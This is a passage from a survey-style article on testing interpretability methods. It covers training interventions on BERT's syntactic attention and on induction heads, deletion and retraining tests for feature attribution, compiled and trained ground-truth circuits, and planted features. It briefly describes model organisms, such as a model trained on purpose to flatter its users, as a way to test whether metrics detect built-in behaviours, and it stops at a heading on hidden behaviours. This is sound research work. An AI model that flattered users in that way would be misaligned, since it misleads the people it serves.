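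They trained BERT from three random seeds. In each run, the prediction loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The UAS shot up at the start of this period and levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards. To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. The formula gives an answer even for a smooth curve, so they repeated the analysis with continuous scores in place of accuracy, and with the distance the weights had travelled in place of the number of steps. The sudden changes remained.

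Even if the structure came first, the ability may not depend on it. The ability can also seem to appear later than it did, because researchers usually measure abilities through a model's outputs. In Pythia-1B, as in the earlier probing experiments, information was readable before the outputs reflected it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took an early checkpoint's activations for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and converted them into word scores. The wrong verb "is" scored higher than "are" with the checkpoint's own output matrix, but "are" scored higher when they applied the finished model's output matrix to the same activations.

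He and colleagues also trained small models that differed in how fast this matrix learned. When it learned faster, the outputs aligned with the activations sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Part of the delay between the structure and the ability appearing in BERT could therefore come from its output layer.

### Promoting and suppressing syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues then added a regulariser to BERT's training:

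loss = prediction error + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser identified as grammatically linked. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ penalises strong attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it.

The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language tasks for which the researchers gave each model some extra training. Lower loss is better.

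| Training | Loss, 100K | GLUE, 100K | BLiMP, 100K | Loss, 300K | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

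When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, neither the UAS nor BLiMP accuracy showed its usual sudden rise. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. Their results support a weaker claim, that suppression blocked the normal development of these abilities but did not remove them entirely. The suppressed models' BLiMP accuracy stayed above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and their advantage over guessing was about 70% of the ordinary models' at 100,000 steps and about half at 300,000. The gap between the suppressed and ordinary models at 300,000 steps is imprecise because each average has a standard error of 0.05.

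The promoted models help test whether the regulariser lowered grammar scores only by damaging the model in general. They had a much higher loss than the suppressed models and did worse on GLUE, yet their grammar scores on BLiMP were as good as those of ordinary models, so general damage of that kind evidently need not lower BLiMP accuracy. When Chen and colleagues shifted the timing of the structure, the ability still appeared after it, which is further evidence that the two are connected.

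It is less clear what the ability depends on. The penalty applies to strong attention between linked words in every head, so it trains BERT to rely less on the most informative words, whether or not any head specialises. Chen and colleagues allow that the important factor may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. A model trained with the penalty throughout also lacks the structure when it is tested, so its poor grammar could mean that the structure is needed for learning, at test time, or both. Starting the penalty only after the structure has formed would help to separate these possibilities.

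Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training but made the models worse later. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting words. When the structure was suppressed, the loss dropped suddenly at an earlier point, around 6,000 steps, and predictions improved first for words surrounded by long stretches of text. The researchers suggest that these models relied more on the general content of a passage than on nearby grammar.

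If the two strategies compete, a short period without syntactic attention might let the other one start developing first. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more strongly, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 1.75 instead of 1.77. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the best loss at that checkpoint, so this comparison probably overstates the method's benefit. By 300,000 steps the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Longer suppression did lasting harm, because the spike in UAS never occurred. The worst time to lift the penalty was during the sudden change at around 6,000 steps.

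### Why the score did not correlate with ability

Before these experiments, evidence from finished models gave little reason to think syntactic attention mattered. Chen and colleagues compared 25 published BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and found no significant correlation between UAS and either prediction loss or BLiMP accuracy. They report R² values of −2,821 and −317. An ordinary fitted line cannot have a negative R² on its own data, so these values must come from some other calculation and are little help in judging the strength of the relationship.

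A structure can be necessary for learning and still show no correlation, because ordinary training may give every model enough of it. Let s be the structure's score and g the grammar score, and suppose that

g = 0.5 + 0.25 × min(s/0.4, 1).

If every finished model has s between 0.45 and 0.60, then g is 0.75 in all of them and does not correlate with s. But a regulariser that holds s at 0.2 lowers g to 0.625. There is some evidence that BERT has a similar threshold, above which more of the structure makes no difference. In the models where Chen and colleagues promoted the structure, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before UAS had levelled off, so the structure apparently did not have to develop fully before accuracy could improve.

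Another explanation is that the structure may matter only early in training, in which case its strength at the end may depend on what happened later. Two training runs could both have had the structure when it mattered and then kept different amounts of it.

The correlation would also be missing if the structure never did anything. The 25 finished models were not enough to tell these cases apart, because they all fell within the range that ordinary training produces. Training with the regulariser produced models outside that range, which made it possible to tell the cases apart.

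### Induction heads

There has been a similar debate about attention heads that copy from earlier text. Suppose a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again. A head in an earlier layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked with "Mr". An induction head in a later layer uses this mark to find "Dursley" and makes it a more likely next word.

To detect these heads, researchers feed a model a random sequence of s tokens twice. At each position in the second copy, they measure how much attention the head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy:

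score = (1/(s − 1)) Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1),

where A is the attention weight and i runs from 1 to s − 1. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads form suddenly in language models, just as the models improve at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples or other information in the prompt. They proposed that the heads cause much of this ability. According to Chen and colleagues, Olsson's team tested whether the heads were responsible for the sudden change by modifying the transformer's architecture to mimic induction circuits. If the change happens at a different time when the mechanism is easier to acquire, the mechanism probably drives it. But making a structure easier to form cannot show that a network would fail to learn without it.

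In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method called clamping, which overwrites chosen activations with fixed or computed values at every training step while the rest of the network learns. They used transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each input showed two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third character from the same class as one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so memorising them did not help.

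Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the network had learned only to choose between the two labels it was shown. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. In the finished network, the strongest head alone could reach about 98% accuracy, and so could the other seven together. Singh and colleagues then trained networks with only one working head in the second layer. Each head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly than the full set, so the extra heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

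Clamping also helped explain why the change was sudden. Singh and colleagues used a small model in which several quantities multiply together, so each one is learned slowly until the others are in place. In its simplest form, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and the slope with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc. If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the size of the slope is only about 0.01, so a barely moves until b and c have grown. If a starts at 0.1 but b and c are already fixed at 1, the size is 0.9, and a is learned quickly.

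The real network had three such parts, which passed on information about the previous item, matched the current character to an earlier one, and copied the label to the output. When the first part was supplied from the start, the sudden change took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When everything except the copying was supplied, the loss fell smoothly. Adding more classes of character slowed the matching, and adding more labels slowed the copying. A finished network contains all three parts, but inspecting it does not show which one delayed the others. However, the experiment used tiny networks on an artificial task, and all of them still learned by induction, so it could not show whether a language model needs induction heads for other kinds of in-context learning.

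Finished language models do not help much with that question either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured eight small ones, and the best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978. The rank correlation between this score and the benefit the model got from context was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight models (p = 0.139). Because every model scored high, there was also little variation to correlate with that benefit. Removing the top head did impair copying from context, but removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more.

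### Interventions on larger language models

Recent training experiments on induction heads, rather than syntactic attention, used models with around a billion parameters, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT. Their findings differ from the BERT result. Weakening the induction heads reduced copying but left other in-context abilities largely intact.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same text. For one model, they left a word out of the training loss whenever it and the word before it had already appeared together in the passage. Once "the Dursleys" had occurred, for example, predicting "Dursleys" after "the" again didn't count toward the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss and removed most of the reward for copying.

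The number of heads that ever scored above 0.8 for induction fell from 12 out of 128 to one, and accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model that left out the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with less reward for copying. This control, a kind that the experiments on class selectivity lacked, shows that the loss of copying did not come just from having fewer tokens to learn from.

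Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 19.5% for the altered model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, the right answer also appears among the examples in the prompt, so a model can succeed by copying it. When they removed such examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Any answer copied from the remaining examples is wrong, so this gap doesn't show that the altered model was better at working out new answers. The results do show that the altered model developed this ability despite having much weaker induction heads, and at about the same time as the ordinary model.

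The suppression was only partial, so the remaining heads could have supplied enough induction if the model needs only a little, as may be true of syntactic attention in BERT. A stricter version of the method cut repetition accuracy by 89%. When the examples did not contain the answer, the resulting model and the ordinary one differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the resulting model still did better on 16 of them. The main comparison used one random seed, two further seeds were run under somewhat different computing conditions, and accuracy was low on many tasks. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

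The experiment also exposed a problem with a metric that researchers had used to determine when in-context learning emerges during training. The metric is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which is positive if more context helps. It jumped suddenly in the ordinary model and got worse over training in the altered one, although both learned the tasks that require new answers. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable, so the metric had mostly been measuring copying.

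In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to promote induction heads by mixing short random sequences, each followed by a copy of itself, into the early training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Other models got reversed copies or both kinds. At the two smaller sizes, the best variants had slightly more induction heads than ordinary models, and the heads appeared in earlier layers. At one billion parameters, the ordinary models had more, so the paper's summary that the method "reliably increases induction-head activity" does not hold for its largest models.

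The added copying brought no consistent improvement in learning from examples, and it made predictions of ordinary text worse at every size. Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads from the finished models. At one billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on a set of simple in-context tasks by 19.5% in the ordinary models and by 8.7–14.5% in the models trained with added copying. The ordinary models relied most on these heads at the smaller sizes, where they had fewer of them. The measurements are noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest ordinary models raised accuracy by 17%, but they don't support the idea that models with more induction heads are better at learning from examples.

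Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet (2026), who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a small language model (3 million parameters) by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. None of these experiments on induction suppressed syntactic attention, so they don't show whether larger models need it to learn grammar.

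## Does retraining test the model or the data?

Researchers also use retraining to check explanations of how a model uses its inputs. Feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, score each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers often check these scores by deleting the highest-scoring parts and measuring how much performance falls. Performance may fall because the model lost information it needed, or only because the altered inputs differ from the data it was trained on. Retraining on altered inputs can remove that difference, but researchers are then testing a different network from the one the scores describe.

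### Deleting inputs from a frozen model

A typical deletion test starts with an image x₀ and deletes more of its top-ranked pixels at each of L steps, for instance by painting them grey. If f is the model's confidence in its original answer, the score is the average fall:

(1/(L + 1)) Σ [f(x₀) − f(x_k)], for k from 0 to L

If confidence goes from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, the drops from the starting value are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the score is 0.3. A better attribution method should get a higher score.

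The trouble is that the model never saw images with grey holes during training. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always equal the right answer, which is +1 or −1 equally often. A model answers with the sign of

x₁ + 3(1 − x₂²),

counting zero as positive. On real data x₂² is always 1, so the second term vanishes and the model answers with x₁. Flipping x₂ makes no difference. But deleting x₂ by setting it to 0 adds 3 to the sum, so the model always answers +1 and its accuracy falls to 50%. The test makes x₂ look important only because the model reacts badly to a value it never met. Ablating units inside a network can mislead in the same way.

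In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet to 76.7% accuracy, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image. The frozen network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained on images with the same share of pixels replaced reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still in the images.

### Remove and retrain

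Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
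4. Compare the result with rankings that ignore the model, such as a random one.

If an attribution method finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does with a random ranking.

The first test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. A deliberately wrong ranking put those four last. Without retraining, deleting the uninformative inputs quickly lowered accuracy, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs were deleted.

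They then tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of birds and food, training five networks for each setting. The table gives some of the ImageNet results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from black. VarGrad adds noise to the image 15 times and measures how much each pixel's gradient varies.

| Ranking | 10% deleted | 50% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
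| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Plain gradient | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did worse than random at every level. Their figures support this, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random at the 10% level on all three datasets.

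Part of this result comes from the sign of the scores. A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. A patch of fur, for example, may suggest "cat" but suggest "dog" more strongly, and so count against "cat". The negative score marks the fur as relevant but puts it last in the ranking. ROAR deletes the highest scores first, so the fur stays in place and the retrained network can use it to recognise cats. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) instead ranked pixels by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. In one example, which used Integrated Gradients and deleted 90% of the pixels, accuracy was 6% lower than after random deletion. Hooker and colleagues had likewise found that squaring the scores, which also discards the sign, made all three methods slightly better than random.

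### Two inputs with the same information

When inputs duplicate one another, retraining can fail to show which ones the original model uses. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ both always equal the right answer. A simpler model could answer with the sign of x₁ and ignore x₂.

| Input deleted | Frozen model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% |
| One of them, chosen at random for each example | 75% | 100% |
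| Both | 50% | 50% |

An attribution method that correctly identifies x₁ scores no better on ROAR than one that identifies x₂ or picks at random. The frozen test correctly favors the method that identifies x₁, because this model behaves normally when inputs are set to zero. Retraining shows that x₁ was not needed for prediction, but it does not show that the original model relied on x₁ completely.

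Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the network they test is not the one they explain, and that duplicate inputs can hide importance. They suggested deleting inputs at several levels and looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once every copy is gone. In the two-input case, that drop comes only after both inputs are deleted, which leaves nothing to rank. Photographs also contain a great deal of duplication, since accuracy was still 63.5% with a tenth of the pixels.

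*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with duplicates by recomputing the ranking after each round of deletion and retraining. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model can still tell the sentiment from "liked" after "great" is deleted. But the retrained model depends on "liked", so a good attribution method will rank it first in the next round. In the two-input example, the method would rank x₁ first and then, after retraining, x₂. With several irrelevant inputs added, a random ranking would usually leave x₁ or x₂ in place, so the correct method could be told apart from it.

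However, the second ranking explains the second model. Madsen and colleagues say that their test can evaluate an architecture but not a specific trained model. The architecture made a large difference. Integrated Gradients scored −14% for an older recurrent network and 57% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same language inference task, where 0% means no better than random and 100% is the best possible score.

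### What the shape of the hole gives away

A retrained network can also learn from the deletions. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If a good attribution method identifies the object's pixels and they are deleted, the hole shows where the object was. The retrained network still gets every answer right, so the method fails the test even though it identified the right pixels.

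Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks can be large. They trained a network on CIFAR10 using only the masks, which mark the deleted pixels, with no pixel values at all. With one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. They divide the information that the altered image x′ gives about the class C into three terms, where M is the mask and I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B:

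I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is what the test should measure, and the second is what the mask reveals. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, for example when every deleted pixel has the same colour.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes deleted pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

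Rong and colleagues compared how eight attribution methods ranked with and without retraining. When they deleted the most important pixels first, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.15 with a fixed filling colour and 0.84 with the new filling. When they deleted the least important first, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.94. They concluded that retraining was unnecessary. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

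This agreement also has a less welcome explanation. If x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels, ROAD replaces a deleted x₁ with roughly the value of x₂. The frozen model then still answers correctly every time, although x₁ is the only input it uses. ROAD would agree with retraining here because both miss the model's dependence on x₁. Direct neighbours in CIFAR10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the filled-in values may often give the frozen model information that a retrained one would have found in other pixels. Rong and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of making the inputs less strange.

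ROAD has become a common compromise. *H-Sets* (2026) chose it over plain deletion, which produces strange images, and over ROAR, which takes more compute. The paper also states that deleting the most or the least important pixels first gives the same results, but the correlation between the two orders in Rong and colleagues' tests on frozen models was only 0.58. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) says only that ROAD reduces some of the artefacts, without removing every effect of unfamiliar inputs. Plain deletion also remains in use. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) scores attribution methods with two kinds of replacement because the choice can affect the result.

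### Blurring the explanation improves its score

Both ROAR and ROAD also give better scores to deletions that form solid blocks. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted 90% of the pixels in photographs of birds without using any model to choose them. Retrained networks reached 62.0% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5.3% when they formed one random rectangle. A large rectangle can cover the whole bird, while scattered deletions leave traces of it.

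They then blurred the maps from real attribution methods before choosing which pixels to delete. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though many of the improvements were small.

This makes VarGrad's success harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods spread their deletions across the image. VarGrad may have found what the classifier used, or it may have gained from deleting solid areas. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the top-ranked pixels, deleting the rest and retraining. When they kept 10% of the pixels, Integrated Gradients beat VarGrad on all three datasets. On ImageNet, VarGrad scored 53.4%, below both Integrated Gradients (70.4%) and a random ranking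 (63.6%), even though it had done best when the top-ranked pixels were deleted.

### Models trained to accept missing inputs

Another approach is to prepare the model for deletions in advance instead of retraining it for each test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) did this with RoBERTa in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They left half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the others, they picked a rate between 0% and 100% and hid that share of the words at random. This did not lower normal performance on any of 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long.

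After ordinary training, the model did worse on texts with every word masked than a baseline that always guesses the most common class, so the masks were misleading it. After the special training, it did about as well as that baseline. Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masked texts produced unusual activations. Only the specially trained models passed consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was masked.

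The deletion test now applies to the model people would use, but the training can change which inputs that model relies on. In the two-input example, x₁ is sometimes missing during training, and the model can then answer correctly only by using x₂, so it learns to use both. Deleting x₁ afterwards leaves accuracy at 100%, which is a correct result for this model, but a model trained without deletions might still rely on x₁ alone. The method therefore suits someone who can choose how to train the model they deploy, but not someone who has to explain an existing model.

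### When the two tests disagree

A frozen test measures whether this model's performance depends on the deleted inputs, while a retraining test shows whether a network of the same kind could learn the task without them. In the two-input example both are true, so the results look opposite but are both correct. The same distinction applies between parts that are necessary at test time and structures that are necessary for learning.

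*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. But an explanation is faithful if it reflects how a particular model reached its answer, and ROAR gives better evidence that this model used the deleted pixels than that it ignored them. If the original model ignored them, it would give the same answers on the altered images, so at least one set of weights would keep its full accuracy there. If the retrained model is much less accurate than that, either training failed to find a good solution or the original model depended on something in the deleted set. It may not have depended on every pixel in the set, and deleting a random rectangle could cause a similar drop. If the retrained model stays accurate, the original may have either used or ignored the deleted pixels.

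Cai and colleagues propose a test that falls between freezing the whole model and retraining all of it. They keep only the top-ranked inputs, freeze the model's hidden layers and retrain just the output layer. If the hidden layers use only x₁, keeping x₁ gives 100% accuracy and keeping x₂ gives 50%, whereas full retraining would give 100% in both cases. The test is about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes. However, if a hidden unit carries x₂ but the original model's output doesn't depend on that unit, as with unit c in the three-unit network, retraining the output layer can make x₂ appear to matter as much as x₁.

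## Do metrics find behaviours that were built in on purpose?

Nobody knows which pixels an ordinary classifier uses, so when an attribution method does well on a deletion test, researchers cannot check the result against the right answer. They can instead build a network whose workings or behaviour they already know (the ground truth) and see whether a metric gives the right result.

Researchers can build a behaviour into a model on purpose in three main ways. They can convert a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a chosen circuit, or train an ordinary model to behave in a chosen way. A model organism is a model with a behaviour trained in on purpose.

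A model organism usually provides less ground truth than a converted program. Converting a program fixes which parts compute what, whereas training a model to flatter its users fixes only the behaviour, and the trainer may not know which parts produce it. Knowing the behaviour isn't enough to identify those parts, since even the three-unit network could produce the same outputs without using b. A model organism can therefore test whether a metric detects flattery, but not whether the metric identifies the parts responsible.

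### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that gathers information from several positions becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

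One program, which Miller and colleagues also used, computes the share of characters so far that are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the answer.

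*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) tested ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits, on this network and another that reverses a list. ACDC starts with every connection in the network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the activation with its value on a different input and measures how far the output moves from the original. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the connection. Conmy and colleagues then counted how many of the true circuit's connections ACDC had kept and how many others it had kept by mistake.

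The two true circuits had 10 and 15 connections. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with values from other inputs, but it recovered them perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zeros instead. Miller and colleagues later showed that the two kinds of replacement define different circuits. So even when every weight is known, someone still has to decide what counts as part of the circuit. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used a different definition for its four compiled networks, counting any attention component that writes something non-trivial to the residual stream. The paper also points out that a compiled network performs only one task, so no input switches the circuit off. Methods that contrast inputs that need the circuit with inputs that don't therefore can't be tested in the normal way on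 these networks.

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and their variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

The training rewarded the compressed network for matching the original's output and every layer. Even so, a compressed network for sorting numbers reached almost perfect accuracy while the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. The original represented each number's target position as a row of zeros with a single 1, while the compressed network seemed to use one value instead. The compiler's labels no longer described the compressed network's mechanism exactly. Lindner and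 colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Networks trained to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to combine a known circuit with more natural weights. They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of a program to a part of a new transformer. During training, they run the transformer on one input but replace the activation of an assigned part with its value on another input. They make the same replacement in the program and penalise the transformer if the two outputs differ.

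This leaves the other parts of the transformer free to interfere. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three units:

a = 3x + 2, p = x, q = −x

Only a is assigned to the program. If x is 1 and the other input is 4, the network's normal output is 5, and replacing a gives 14, which matches the program. But replacing p gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a unit outside the supposed circuit affects the output. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also replaces the activations of unassigned parts during training and penalises any change in the output.

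They trained each of their 16 main networks until it passed both kinds of test on every validation example, and later expanded the collection to 86. The distribution of weights was much closer to an ordinary network's than a compiled network's is. They then used the 16 networks to compare five circuit-finding methods, scoring each by how well it ranked the true connections above the others.

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), a method that learns which components it can mask without changing the output. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison on a handful of tasks had not shown a clear difference between the two. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches, but it did not beat a refined version that uses integrated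 gradients.

This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained each one until it passed every test. Subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching rely on gradients, so both methods might do better on ordinary networks. A method that failed because of the tiny gradients could still work on large language models, although Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on such small networks will not work on them.

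Which parts seem to belong to a circuit also depends on the kind of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced parts outside the circuit with their average values, it had no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did. This can happen because the training lets a part outside the circuit add a constant to the calculation, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

### Comparing methods on language models

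Each InterpBench network performs a single small task. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on four tasks and five models. It has two tracks, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how a competition based on the benchmark scored each track. In the circuit track, each team submits circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. In the other track, each team specifies where and how a model represents a variable that matters for the task. The organisers change the variable there and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

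Mueller and colleagues found that methods based on attribution or mask learning were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions in activation space carry a variable, was best at finding variables. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. This fits the finding that partly random SAEs often perform nearly as well as trained ones, although the two studies measured different things.

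Entrants to the competition improved on these results. In the circuit track, they combined methods and filtered out components whose effects were unstable. In the variable track, methods that used nonlinear functions did substantially better. The variable-track gains need careful interpretation because a sufficiently flexible function can match a network to almost any algorithm. Running the same methods on randomised networks would show how much of the improvement comes from the function.

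Computing faithfulness doesn't require knowing the true circuit, so the benchmark can include models whose mechanisms nobody built in. But Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness depends on the choice of ablation, so the circuit scores depend on it too.

### Planting a feature in the data

Another option is to control which inputs a model can learn from. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A classifier might learn that a timestamp means cancer. But adding timestamps to the positive images does not prove that the classifier uses them, because it could still rely on medical signs.

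Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original images less informative. They keep each image's label with probability r and otherwise flip it, then add the planted feature to every image whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r is 0.5. In that case, a classifier that scores well above 50% on a reasonably large test set must be using the feature.

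They trained 100 classifiers, each on photographs of two similar bird species. The planted feature was a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Seventy of the classifiers scored over 95%. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of the attribution that fell inside the altered area F:

share(F) = Σ |sᵢ| for pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| for all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. Since almost all of the classifier's success comes from the altered area, the share should be close to 1. The best of five methods was SHAP, which uses game theory to estimate each feature's contribution. On average, it gave 69% of the attribution to an altered area that covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the area received about 3.3 times as much as one outside. This is better than random, but nearly a third of the attribution still fell on pixels that carried no information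 about the label.

The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence caused the answer. They also did not consistently improve as the planted feature became easier to see, except for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP therefore did worse on less visible watermarks, which is a drawback because people most need help with features they would not notice themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, which researchers sometimes read as a measure of how much each word matters. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs).

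Attention weights did not identify the important words here, but they may still describe the model accurately. The network processed each review in both directions before applying attention, so its activation at "beer" could already carry information about a nearby "the".

A planted feature may also fail to provide the intended ground truth. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early test of this kind and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight unimportant features. Zhou and colleagues object that such tests can mark a correct explanation as wrong. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a classifier can answer "negative" because the top is empty, and highlighting the top would then be correct. They therefore include every place where a watermark could appear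 in the altered area in their formula. In another early test, with dogs and birds on different backgrounds, they found that a classifier could do well using the animals alone, so one could not assume that it used the background.

They advise "dry running" an attribution method on models certain to use a known feature before trusting it on a real model. This checks claims about which inputs matter, but not claims about what any unit inside the network does.

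### Models with hidden behaviours

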